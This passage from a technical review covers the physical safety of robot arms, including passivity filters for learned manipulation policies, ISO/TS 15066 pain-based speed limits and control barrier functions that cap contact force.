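The maze, door and pendulum policies all learned by trial and error. Most current manipulation policies learn from demonstrations, and they need limits too. In *PAC-ACT* (2026), a policy called ACT, which predicts several actions at a time, had a median peak force of 105.4 N over 50 episodes of a contact task, well above the safety threshold of 60 N. Further training with a penalty for excessive force made contact gentler, but a penalty doesn't guarantee that the force will stay below the threshold.

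Zhang, Dai and colleagues attribute slow progress on the safety of vision-language-action models partly to a lack of recorded contact failures and near misses. An energy-based filter doesn't need such recordings, but it can let force build up when a policy sends actions in batches. Suppose a batch moves the wiping arm's target by 5 cm in half a second, and the filter holds the arm back. The later actions still move the target as if the arm had kept up, so the 1,000 N/m spring stretches by up to 5 cm and can pull with up to 50 N. The filter therefore also needs a cap on the distance between the arm and its target, like the one Luo and colleagues used.

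Cao, Li and You (2026), in *PaCo-VLA*, tested a passivity filter on policies of this kind. Their own system gives the vision-language-action model less control over the motors. The model identifies the object and the stage of the task, and proposes a mass, damping and stiffness for the arm to imitate. A 250 Hz filter then does three things:

- It clips each value to a fixed range.
- It raises the damping, or slows the growth of the mass, so that a growing mass doesn't add energy.
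- It charges a tank for every increase in mass or stiffness, and makes only as much of the change as the tank can pay for.

Raising the stiffness draws energy from the tank, in an amount calculated from the largest stretch the designer allows for. If that stretch is 5 cm, going from 200 to 1,000 N/m takes 1 J, which Cao and colleagues multiply by 1.2 as a margin. The energy leaves this tank as soon as the spring stiffens, whereas in some tanks it leaves only when the arm moves. But the tank starts with 10 J, so it would still allow the change with a hand trapped.

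Their filter met its passivity condition in all 1,000 tests with deliberately bad proposals. Without the enforcement step, 50.5% of the proposals violated the condition. The proof uses velocity relative to the arm's current reference position, so it leaves out energy that a moving reference supplies. During steady wiping, for example, the cloth moves at the same velocity as its target, so the relative velocity is zero even though the motors deliver 1 W.

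Cao and colleagues also ran five existing policies in simulation with and without a safety filter. A trial counted as safe if it stayed within limits on force, torque and passivity.

| Policy | Safe without filter | Safe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 73.1% | 82.7% | 0% | 0.8% |
| π0.5 | 87.5% | 95.8% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Diffusion Policy | 99.3% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
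| ACT | 100% | 100% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Octo | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The filter made the two least safe policies safer without reducing their success. They still weren't reliable, and 17% of OpenVLA's trials were unsafe even with the filter. Octo's perfect safety record is weak evidence that it is safe, because it never completed an insertion and may seldom have pushed hard.

In the same comparison as the last four policies, Cao and colleagues' own system succeeded in 73.6% of trials, and all its trials were safe. The filter barely changed the other policies' success rates, so it can't account for this one. A more likely cause is that the model only selects from ready-made movements instead of generating every motion.

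On a real arm, the system inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials. A controller with an energy tank succeeded in 18, and one with the same kind of filter but no information from the model succeeded in 11. All three had some protection, so this experiment doesn't show how an unfiltered policy would have performed.

Cao and colleagues monitor force and torque separately from the passivity filter. Their default settings slow the arm when the sideways force reaches 15 N and stop it at 25 N. A passivity filter needs this addition because a system can satisfy its passivity condition and still exceed a force or torque limit, as happened in about nine of 192 connector trials in another of their simulations. The system never violated its passivity condition in any of the trials.

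## From human pain and injury data to speed and energy limits

The energy budgets and power limits in these filters come from the task or an engineer's judgement, so they don't establish how hard a robot may hit a hand. For industrial robots, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes limits based on the human body. Its 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. One of them, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as force and pressure stay below the limits for each body part.

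According to a 2026 review by Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot systems, adopted these values unchanged as its Annex M. The new edition also now applies the term "collaborative" only to an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and workplace, rather than to the robot alone, so a light arm with rounded edges doesn't qualify if it holds a knife.

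### A collision as two masses and a spring

A planner can't command a contact force before contact happens, so the standard converts each force limit into a speed limit. It treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k.

The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that moment both masses move at the same speed v*, and because momentum is conserved, m_Rv = (m_R + m_H)v*. The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is

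½m_Rv² − ½(m_R + m_H)v*² = ½μv²,  with μ = m_Rm_H/(m_R + m_H)

μ is the reduced mass. The missing energy is all in the spring, which holds F²/(2k) when it pushes with force F. Setting F to the highest permitted force F_max gives the speed limit:

v_max = F_max/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the standard's values for each body region. Hands and fingers have a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The standard doubles the force limit for brief contact, to 280 N, and at that force the tissue stores 0.52 J. If the wiping arm has a reflected mass of 3 kg, the reduced mass of arm and hand is 0.5 kg, so the arm may hit a hand at up to about 1.4 m/s.

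That speed assumes that the hand can recoil. A hand lying on the table can't recoil from a blow from above, so the model gives it an infinite mass. The reduced mass is then the arm's full 3 kg, and the speed limit drops to 0.6 m/s. If the designer also applies the 140 N limit for sustained contact, the energy allowed in the tissue falls to 0.13 J and the speed limit to 0.3 m/s. The wiping arm's speed limit therefore depends on its direction of motion, because a cloth sliding in from the side pushes the hand along the table, while one coming down traps it.

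The table gives speeds for a 3 kg arm and several body parts. The standard does not double the limit for the face.

| Body part | Limit for sustained force (N) | Stiffness (N/m) | Mass (kg) | Speed limit, brief contact, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed limit, sustained contact, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75,000 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Chest | 140 | 25,000 | 40 | 1.1 | 0.51 |
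| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75,000 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 50,000 | 75 | 1.2 | 0.57 |

The standard's masses differ from the actual weights of the body parts. Zanella and colleagues note that a typical forearm weighs 1.4 kg, but the standard uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh, the standard uses the mass of the whole body because a standing person can't pull a leg away.

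A lighter robot protects a trapped hand much more than a free one. Even an infinitely heavy robot could hit a free hand at 1.3 m/s, compared with 1.4 m/s for the 3 kg arm. When the hand is trapped, the speed limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the robot's reflected mass, and an arm with a reflected mass of 15 kg may move at only 0.26 m/s.

The standard derives the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't bounce apart. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* criticises this as too cautious, because real collisions are partly elastic. Zanella and colleagues argue that the assumption makes no difference, because the force peaks at the greatest compression, before any rebound. They are right within the model, although real tissue is not an ideal spring.

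The model also leaves out the force from the motors. At 0.25 m/s, the 3 kg arm would hit a trapped hand with a peak force of about 119 N from its motion alone. If the motors keep pushing with 20 N, the peak is about 140 N. The peak comes roughly 10 ms after contact, so a policy that sends ten commands a second can't prevent it, and the arm has to be slow enough before it touches anything.

### How heavy the arm is at the point of contact

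The speed limit for a trapped hand depends on the arm's reflected mass, which an engineer can calculate from the arm's equation of motion:

m_u = (uᵀΛ⁻¹u)⁻¹,  with Λ⁻¹ = JM⁻¹Jᵀ

u is a unit vector in the direction of contact, and J is the part of the Jacobian that gives the linear velocity of the contact point. The matrix Λ⁻¹ converts a force at that point into the acceleration it causes. A push of 1 N along u accelerates the point along u by uᵀΛ⁻¹u, and force divided by acceleration is mass.

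The standard offers a simpler estimate, M/2 + m_L, where M is the total mass of the arm's moving parts and m_L is the payload. It ignores posture and direction. To see the effect, take a uniform bar of mass M that swings on a hinge at one end and carries nothing:

| Where and how someone pushes the bar | Reflected mass | Standard's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways at the tip | M/3 | M/2 |
| Sideways halfway along | 4M/3 | M/2 |
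| Lengthwise, towards the hinge | Infinite | M/2 |

The estimate is too conservative at the tip and unsafe in the other two cases. On a real arm, the two unsafe cases correspond roughly to a blow from the elbow and a thrust from a nearly straight arm. According to the standard, designers should avoid contact in nearly straight postures.

For the Franka arm, a common seven-joint research robot, the standard's estimate of reflected mass is about 5.5 kg. Zanella and colleagues calculated the reflected mass at points 5 cm apart throughout the arm's workspace, in 20 directions at each point. Using the standard's estimate instead lowered the average speed limit by 30% for the face but only 10% for a free hand. In some postures, the reflected mass may be higher than the estimate, which these averages would not show.

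The more exact formula gave a less safe speed when Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022, *ISO/TS 15066*) tested it on a Franka arm. They drove the arm into a fixed force gauge with a spring as stiff as a hand, for which the force limit was 280 N. The standard's mass value allowed a speed of 0.40 m/s, which produced peak forces of 289 N and 228 N at two places in the workspace. The calculated mass was 2.9 kg, which allowed 0.55 m/s and raised the peaks to 413 N and 347 N, well above the limit.

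A free mass would have to weigh about 7.5 kg to produce 413 N at 0.55 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues say a usable model would also need to include how quickly the robot senses contact and how far it travels while braking. The standard's overestimate of the mass may have accidentally compensated, in part, for these omissions.

A designer can also try to make the arm lighter at the point of contact. A seven-joint arm can use its spare joint to take a posture that lowers its reflected mass in the direction of a likely collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use an impedance controller to lower the arm's apparent mass, and in simulation their arms moved faster while still satisfying the standard's formula. This method is difficult to apply during an impact because the controller has to react before the contact force peaks. With a trapped hand, a 1,000 Hz loop has only about ten steps to do so.

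### What the pain studies measured

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that, for the hand, the standard's pressure limits for pinching come from an experiment, while its force limits for blunt contact are preliminary estimates from older literature. The 140 N and 280 N in the speed formula are force limits, so they are based on the weaker evidence.

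The experiment at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. A device slowly pressed a metal tip, 14 mm square with rounded edges, into the skin. Each subject stopped the device when the pressure became slightly painful.

The standard sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of these pain thresholds, so three quarters of the subjects felt slight pain at or below the limit.

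The Mainz pressures may also be too high. Behrens and colleagues repeated the test on 11 people with the same kind of device and tip, and the Mainz values were nearly three times theirs on average. For the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in the repeat. The Mainz pressure is also hard to reconcile with the force threshold of only 36 N that the Mainz team reported for the abdomen, because the tip had an area of about 2 cm².

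Eleven people are too few to settle the question, but a Korean experiment with 90 men also gave pressures much closer to the lower values. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, had already recommended that future standards use their measurements instead, but the 2025 standard kept the old limits.

Behrens and colleagues' main experiment tested both impacts and pinching on 112 people at 28 places on the body, usually with about 40 people for each combination of place and load. They left out the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions. For impacts, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot repeatedly, usually 0.05 m/s faster each time, until the person said it hurt. Straps held the body part still, and sleep masks and headphones kept people from bracing.

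For blunt impacts on the back of the hand, Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 250 N, fairly close to the standard's 280 N. In their fitted distribution, about four in five people would feel pain at 280 N and one in twenty at 90 N. The 119 N blow that the wiping arm delivers to a trapped hand at 0.25 m/s would hurt about one person in seven. To make contact painless for nearly everyone, a designer needs a much lower limit than the standard's.

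The measurements differ far more from the standard on the upper arm and thigh. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, tested both places on 37 men aged 19 to 32. Their pendulum carried either a metal cylinder with a 40 mm radius or a wedge with a 5 mm edge radius. The table compares the limits for brief impacts.

| Body part | Standard (N) | Behrens and colleagues (N) | Han and colleagues, cylinder (N) | Han and colleagues, wedge (N) |
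|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 280 | 250 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Upper arm | 300 | 110 | 272 | 168 |
| Thigh | 440 | 200 | 311 | 255 |

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Han and colleagues let the body part move, while Behrens and colleagues strapped it down and used a foam disc 3 cm wide. Han and colleagues also tested only young men. Behrens and colleagues found that men's thresholds for blunt impacts on the upper arm were about two thirds higher than women's, but found no consistent difference for the back of the hand. Even so, every measured value for the upper arm and thigh is below the standard's limit.

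### Doubling the limit and spreading the load

The factor of two for brief contact is also only approximate. Behrens and colleagues found that the limit for blunt impacts was on average 1.8 times the limit for pinching, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body and was about 1.7 for the back of the hand. Where the ratio is near 1.1, doubling a correct pinching limit would permit almost twice the impact force that people accepted.

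According to Behrens and Pliske, the permitted force also depends on contact area. For a small area, it is the pressure limit times the area. Once that product reaches the force limit, a larger area no longer raises the permitted force.

Zanella and colleagues conclude that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² lets the robot move twice as fast. That holds only while pressure is the stricter limit. Behrens and colleagues' impact limits for the back of the hand are 470 N/cm² and 250 N, so force becomes the stricter limit above about 0.5 cm² if the pressure is even. A 20 cm² cloth pad therefore protects the hand from high local pressure, but it doesn't allow a harder impact than a 1 cm² pad does.

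### Whether pain limits prevent injury

ISO chose pain as its measure on the assumption that a contact too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure. The pain experiments are consistent with this. None of Behrens and colleagues' subjects had visible skin damage. Han and colleagues saw no bruises and two cases of reddened skin, both after the wedge struck a thigh.

A later experiment tested the assumption directly on 22 people. Over several weeks, a pendulum struck four places on the hand and arm with slowly increasing intensity until a bruise or swelling appeared. The researchers compared the existing pain limits with the 25th percentile of the injury thresholds, the level at which a quarter of people would be injured. The pain limits gave suitable protection, but not at every place tested.

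This supports using pain limits against blunt blows to the hand and arm, but it doesn't cover the head or trunk, or sustained squeezing. The margin between pain and injury also varies. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that causes pain, which would allow faster robots for some parts of the body. They suggest that standards writers discuss whether to allow contact closer to the onset of injury.

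Before 2016, many robotics researchers used energy thresholds from injury research, such as the energy needed to fracture a skull. These vary less from person to person than pain does. But Zanella and colleagues point out that the thresholds come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, so we can learn little from them about bruises and other mild injuries. The energy in the ISO formula is instead calculated from a pain limit and the stiffness of the tissue.

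### One text, several speed limits

Kirschner and colleagues found that the standard defines quasi-static and transient contact inconsistently. In one passage, contact is quasi-static if the body part can't move away and transient if it can. In another, the definitions also depend on how long the contact lasts. Most collaborative arms now stop or back away after a collision, so they may trap a hand for only a fraction of a second. Such contact is quasi-static by the first definition but neither quasi-static nor transient by the second.

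The speed limit for the wiping arm near a hand on the table depends on how the designer models the contact. If the designer treats the brief contact as transient and uses the standard's mass for the hand, the limit is 1.4 m/s. Accounting for the trapped hand lowers it to 0.6 m/s with the transient force limit of 280 N, or 0.3 m/s with the sustained limit of 140 N. By the same model, hitting a trapped hand at 1.4 m/s would produce nearly 700 N.

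Zanella and colleagues find a related gap: for quasi-static contact, the standard lowers the permitted force but doesn't change the mass of the body part in the formula. With a limit of 140 N and a hand mass of 0.6 kg, the wiping arm could move at 0.72 m/s. At that speed, a trapped hand would receive about 340 N, more than twice the limit. They recommend treating the body part's mass as infinite whenever the robot might trap someone.

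Even that correction isn't enough to predict real forces. Kirschner and colleagues applied it to four commercial arms, using the standard's estimate of each robot's mass. The resulting speeds were between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s, but the force still exceeded 280 N in five of eight tests, with a highest reading of 427 N.

They also report that the formula overestimates forces on the back, often by more than 100 N. This finding is doubtful because the formula predicts only about 170 to 260 N at the speeds they list. Readings far below the 420 N limit therefore don't show that the formula is too cautious.

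*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,250 collisions with three robots and shows that the formula can also be too strict. In some settings, a robot could move up to four times as fast as the formula allows and stay within the force limits. A soft commercial skin lowered the impact force by about 40% when the struck object could recoil.

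Svarny and colleagues add the skin's energy to the formula. With a skin of stiffness k_s that can compress by d_s, it becomes

v_max = √(F_max²/(kμ) + k_sd_s²/μ)

Their skin has a stiffness of about 3,000 N/m and can compress by 16 mm, so it can absorb 0.38 J. On the wiping arm, it would raise the limit for sustained contact with a trapped hand from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s. The higher limit applies only if the arm hits the hand with the padded part rather than with a bare edge beside it.

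Both teams conclude that an installer has to measure forces on the actual robot. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that this takes about 50 minutes for one contact point and one body part, or more than five hours for three points and two body parts. To reduce the number of trials, they suggest starting from maps that show how hard a robot hits at each speed in different parts of its workspace. An installer can test a fixed program at the few points where the robot might hit someone, but a learned policy may approach the table along a different path each time, so even with such maps the installer has to test the speed limit over the whole region where the policy can move the robot.

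### Enforcing the limit while the robot works

The most direct method is speed scaling. At each step, the software works out which body part the arm could hit and whether it could trap that part, then calculates the speed limit v_max. If the planned speed v exceeds v_max, the software multiplies the speed along the whole path by v_max/v. With a limit of 0.3 m/s, a descent planned at 0.5 m/s slows to 60% of its speed but follows the same path. The limit applies to relative speed, so if the person raises a hand towards the arm at 0.2 m/s, the arm may approach at only 0.1 m/s.

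How much these limits slow a robot depends on what it can perceive. Zanella and colleagues took as their baseline the speed limit for a Franka arm near a free hand, with the reflected mass known, and compared it with the limits for robots that have less information. A robot that always uses the standard's mass and assumes it could trap the hand is allowed to move at 14% of the baseline speed. If it also can't tell which part of the body it might hit, it has to use the limit for the face, which reduces its speed to 5% of the baseline. The baseline corresponds to a force limit of about 400 N for the hand. With the standard's 280 N, the 5% would be closer to 7%.

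For the wiping arm, the speed limit for contact that traps a person's face is 0.14 m/s. Normal wiping at 0.1 m/s is unaffected, but the arm would have to slow down in the air, where it usually moves at 0.25 m/s. That delay may be cheaper than installing cameras that can reliably distinguish a hand from a face.

When a learned policy drives an arm through a virtual spring, the filter has to limit the arm's energy as well as the speed of the spring's target, because a stretched spring can speed up the arm even if the target is still.

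*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* limits a robot arm's collision energy with a tank whose usable energy equals the permitted collision energy minus the arm's current kinetic energy. The usable energy runs out when the arm reaches its limit. When a different body part becomes the nearest one, the controller changes the reserve that must stay in the tank, which changes how much energy the arm can use.

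If a person pushes the arm and speeds it up, the controller deducts the added energy from the tank. If the tank is already at its reserve, extra damping absorbs the push. When contact slows the arm, the controller credits the lost energy to the tank, which would let the wiping arm work against friction indefinitely. The tank still limits the arm's kinetic energy at any moment, but the table can draw energy from the arm without limit, so the arm is not passive at the contact.

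In a simulation of a seven-joint arm near a person's chest, the tank allowed 1.6 J, and the arm moved faster than the 0.29 m/s that the paper gives as the standard's speed limit. This comparison favours the tank because the 1.6 J comes from the doubled force limit of 280 N, while 0.29 m/s corresponds to the undoubled 140 N. With the doubled force, the speed limit would be 0.58 m/s. A more convincing result came later in the motion, when the tank slowed the arm below the speed limit because the arm's posture and the motion of its other joints had already used up the permitted energy.

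The permitted energy again depends on whether the robot could trap the person. A trapped hand can absorb all of the arm's kinetic energy, so the wiping arm may carry 0.52 J for a brief blow or 0.13 J for sustained contact. A free hand moves away and absorbs only part of the energy, so the arm may carry 3.1 J. Zanella and colleagues criticise designs that apply the limit for trapped body parts everywhere, because this slows the robot needlessly. The limit is stricter still if it also covers the energy in the controller's spring. With 0.13 J in total, a motionless arm could stretch its 1,000 N/m spring by 1.6 cm and press with 16 N, less than the usual 20 N.

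A speed filter or tank in ordinary software can fail along with the rest of the program. Commercial arms therefore also have safety-rated functions, designed to keep working after a fault, that stop the robot when it exceeds a set limit. Svarny and colleagues report that the second strictest of the four safety presets on one such arm, the UR10e, limits power to 200 W, momentum to 10 kg·m/s, tool speed to 0.75 m/s and tool force to 120 N, with a stopping time of up to 300 ms.

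These presets do not by themselves meet the limit for a trapped hand, so an installer has to enter a lower speed. The UR10e's mass is about 15 kg by the standard's estimate, which allows 0.26 m/s. The preset momentum limit allows a 15 kg mass to move at 0.67 m/s, and the formula predicts a peak force of about 700 N at that speed. The 120 N setting can't prevent this peak because it would come about 20 ms after contact, while the arm may need 300 ms to stop.

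Limits on force can also be too strict for contact work. Svarny and colleagues set another arm, the KUKA iiwa, to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 10 N·m. With that setting, the wiping arm would reach the threshold by pressing on the table with its usual 20 N at half a metre from a joint.

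## Barrier functions that limit contact force

A control barrier function slows the arm as the contact force approaches its limit, so the arm can keep working near the limit without crossing it. A safety stop at a fixed force threshold ends the job whenever normal pressing reaches that threshold.

### The nearest allowed command

To use one, the designer writes the arm's dynamics as ż = f(z) + g(z)u, where z holds its positions and velocities and u is the command. The designer then picks a function h(z) that is non-negative in every allowed state and negative in every other, such as the force limit minus the present force. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available command satisfies

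ḣ(z, u) ≥ −α·h(z)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. From an allowed starting state, h therefore stays above h(0)e^(−αt) and never becomes negative. If a disturbance makes h negative, the condition requires it to rise again.

At every step, the filter looks for the allowed command nearest to the policy's command u_π:

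minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ḣ(z, u) ≥ −α·h(z)

This is a quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. With one constraint and no motor limits, a formula gives the solution. The filter leaves u_π unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise shifts it by the shortest distance needed to meet it. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, enforced 168 constraints at once in simulation, at more than 1,000 steps per second.

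When many constraints apply, they sometimes conflict and leave no allowed command. In that case, Morton and Pavone let the program break constraints at a high penalty, and they acknowledge that their method then no longer guarantees safety.

The filter's behaviour also depends on how "nearest" is measured. A filter that minimises the change in joint torques may drag the cloth off its path or swing the elbow. Morton and Pavone instead minimise the change in the end effector's motion and in the motion of the spare joints. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* that a filter can keep h non-negative while the rest of the system's state grows without limit. For example, a filter that constrains only the force under the cloth does not limit how fast the elbow moves.

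### A speed limit for pressing

Suppose the cloth presses on a surface that acts as a spring of stiffness k_e. At a depth δ the force is F = k_eδ, so it rises at the rate k_ev, where v is the speed into the surface. With h = F_max − F, the barrier condition becomes −k_ev ≥ −α(F_max − F), or

v ≤ α(F_max − F)/k_e

If the force limit is 40 N, the stiffness is 10,000 N/m and α = 5 per second, an arm pressing on a table with 20 N may move into it at up to 1 cm/s. At 35 N the speed limit is 2.5 mm/s, and at 40 N it is zero. If something raises the force to 50 N, the limit is −5 mm/s, so the arm must back away at 5 mm/s or faster. The rule doesn't restrict motion along the table.

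If the policy always pushes as hard as the filter allows, the gap between the force and its limit halves every 0.14 seconds. A larger α lets the force rise faster but leaves less time to correct errors.

### Impact

This rule fails at the moment of contact. In the air, F is zero whatever the arm does, so h stays at 40 N and the filter permits any speed. When the cloth touches the table, the limit suddenly becomes 2 cm/s, and an arm that arrives at 0.25 m/s can't slow down that quickly.

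The force then depends on the arm's momentum. In the ISO collision model, it peaks at v√(k_e·m) against a fixed surface, where m is the reflected mass. For the 3 kg arm, the peak reaches 40 N at about 0.23 m/s on this surface and at 0.08 m/s on a trapped hand with the standard's stiffness of 75,000 N/m.

Both speeds leave out the motors' push. If the motors push with a steady 20 N and there is no damping, the contact force peaks at 40 N even when the cloth lands at almost no speed.

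The designer therefore has to limit the approach speed before contact. With 20 N of braking force, the 3 kg arm needs about 5 mm to slow from 0.25 m/s to 2 cm/s. Braking that late requires an estimate of the surface position accurate to within a few millimetres. An unexpected hand on the table would be 2.5 cm closer, so the arm would hit it before starting to brake. If the surface position is less certain, the arm has to slow down further up and descend slowly from there.

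### When the command is a torque

The speed limit above assumes that the filter can set the arm's speed directly. Under torque control, the filter sets a push u, and the arm accelerates according to m·dv/dt = u − F. The barrier condition can't restrict u, because u doesn't appear in ḣ = −k_ev. The number of times h must be differentiated before u appears, here two, is the barrier's relative degree. *Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 survey of the theory, covers barriers whose relative degree is above one.

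The usual remedy is to build a second barrier from the first:

h₂ = ḣ + αh, with the condition ḣ₂ ≥ −βh₂

Here h₂ ≥ 0 is the same speed limit as before, v ≤ v_max. The new condition limits the acceleration to β(v_max − v) − αv. With β = 50 per second, an arm that is at rest and pressing with 20 N may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s², so the motors may push with up to 21.5 N.

The guarantee holds only if h and h₂ both start non-negative. When the cloth lands at 0.25 m/s, h₂ is already far below zero, so the second barrier doesn't solve the impact problem either.

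According to Morton and Pavone, a torque-controlled robot can limit the wrench it commands without a barrier function, because the command sets that wrench immediately. This is simpler than using a barrier, but capping the commanded force at 40 N doesn't cap the contact force during an impact.

*Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (Lawan, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second differentiation by combining joint position and velocity in a single barrier. In simulation, a seven-joint arm stayed within its limits despite a badly wrong model and outside forces. However, the barrier limits joint motion, not contact force.

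### Surfaces of unknown stiffness

The pressing rule needs a value for the stiffness k_e, which differs between a table and a hand. Suppose the filter assumes 10,000 N/m while the cloth presses with 20 N on something with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The filter allows 1 cm/s, so the force rises by 750 N per second instead of 100. A filter that measures the force 1,000 times a second can still react, because the force rises by less than 1 N between measurements. At ten measurements a second, the force rises from 20 N to 95 N in a single step.

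It is safer but slower to use the stiffness of the stiffest likely surface in the rule. With that value set to 75,000 N/m, pressing on the 10,000 N/m table from first touch to 20 N takes about a second instead of 0.14 seconds.

Another option is to adapt to the surface during the task. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) keeps the force between a lower and an upper bound without knowing the surface's stiffness or damping in advance. It assumes that the robot already has a stable force controller with bounded errors. A lower bound would suit wiping, because a cloth that presses too lightly doesn't clean, but it also introduces a hazard if the cloth slips off the table. With a minimum of 10 N and an assumed stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the robot would then have to move the cloth down at 5 mm/s until it pressed on something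 else.

A force barrier allows only very slow motion against very hard surfaces. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulates walls with a stiffness of a million N/m, on which the pressing rule in the example would allow 0.1 mm/s. That design uses barriers to keep the arm inside its workspace, and a controller softens the arm's spring from 20,000 to 3,000 N/m near the boundary. The softer spring reduces the steady pressing force but not the arm's mass.

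### Turning a force limit into a position limit

A robot without a force sensor can instead limit how far it presses into what it touches. In *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) did this for an arm made of two soft segments that bend under air pressure. They argue that softness alone doesn't make such a robot safe, because it can still push too hard or too fast.

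The method starts from the region in which the tip touches nothing. It moves each boundary outwards by the depth at which the surface pushes back with the maximum force, and a barrier keeps the tip inside the enlarged region. With a maximum force of 40 N and a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, that depth is 4 mm. At a corner, two surfaces push on the tip at once. If the corner is right-angled, the total force on a tip 4 mm deep in both surfaces would be 57 N, so the method cuts off that corner of the enlarged region.

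In tests on a physical soft robot arm, the controller kept the force below the limit, while a controller without feedback did not. The surroundings had a known shape and stiffness, and the model did not include friction.

A depth limit controls force only if the robot knows both the stiffness and the position of the surface it touches. If the stiffness is really 75,000 N/m, a depth of 4 mm produces 300 N. If a hand lies on the table, the barrier still measures depth from the tabletop, so it allows the cloth to go 2.9 cm below the top of the hand. A depth limit therefore suits a familiar object that stays in place, but would not protect the person at the table.

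### Governing the target

A reference governor leaves the controller alone and changes only how fast its target moves. The Compliant Explicit Reference Governor, which Gautam and colleagues tested on the whiteboard and the wooden tower, combines three safety margins:

Δ = min(Δ_h, max(Δ_s, Δ_E))

The target moves at a speed proportional to Δ. Δ_h is the margin to limits that always apply, such as joint speed. To find Δ_s, the software simulates how the arm would move if its target stopped now, and checks how far the arm would stay from the surface. Δ_E is proportional to E_max − V, where V is the arm's kinetic energy plus the energy stored in the controller's spring. Δ depends on the larger of Δ_s and Δ_E, so only one of them has to be positive.

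As in the passivity proof for a fixed target, V can't rise while the target is still, so the governor can safely fall back on freezing the target. The governor also limits the arm's energy before contact, which a force barrier doesn't. The energy can exceed E_max while the arm moves through free space, but it has to fall below E_max before the arm gets so close that freezing the target would no longer prevent contact.

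In simulation, a two-joint arm pressed on a wall with less force with the governor than without it, under each of two controllers. A simulated seven-joint arm stayed within its energy cap while sliding along a wall, and in free air it used as much energy as with an ordinary governor.

The energy cap has to be high enough for the task. To press with 20 N through a 1,000 N/m spring, the wiping arm needs 0.2 J. If an impact transferred all of that energy, the force would peak at 63 N on the table or 173 N on a trapped hand. With a 10,000 N/m spring, the arm would need only 0.02 J and the peak on the hand would fall to 55 N, but the pressing force would change by 100 N for each centimetre of error in height.

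The governor's guarantee also does not cover work that the surroundings do on the arm. If the cloth rides up onto the hand, the energy in the 1,000 N/m spring rises to 1 J, and freezing the target leaves the force at 45 N.

### Errors in the contact model

The spring model is often too simple for tasks in which parts slide, tip or lose contact. Simulators for such tasks calculate contact forces by solving a set of equations at every step. Real contact is abrupt, since the force is zero whenever there is a gap. To smooth the transition, many simulators instead require force times gap to equal a small constant κ, so a little force acts before the surfaces touch.

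In *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026) built a force barrier for these simulators. Their filter approximates the next contact force as a linear function of the command and keeps the predicted force below the limit. They tested it on four simulated systems: a box on a surface, an object pushed across a plane, a box tipped on its edge and a hopping robot. The tightened barrier in the table adds a fixed safety margin to the predicted force.

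| System | Force limit | Peak, no filter | Peak, standard barrier | Peak, tightened barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box contact | 0.25 | 0.3033 | 0.2502 | 0.2497 |
| Planar push | 0.245 | 0.3249 | 0.2450 | 0.2450 |
| Box pivot | 0.9 | 1.0890 | 0.9026 | 0.8851 |
| Hopper | 1.3 | 1.4017 | 1.3117 | 1.2225 |

The standard barrier exceeded the limit on all four systems, although by less than 1%. In the planar push it exceeded the limit 26% of the time, by amounts too small to show in the table. This happens because the linear prediction is sometimes too low, so the program accepts a command that it would reject if it used the true model. The tightened barrier never exceeded the limit. It also completed the box pivot and the hop, whereas the standard barrier failed at both.

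Less smoothing makes the prediction more accurate but not always safer. In one test with the box, only one of four values of κ kept the force within its limit, and both smaller and larger values failed. Lee and colleagues therefore test candidate values in simulated runs near the limit and set the margin from the prediction errors in those runs. Neither the value nor the margin is reliable outside the conditions simulated.

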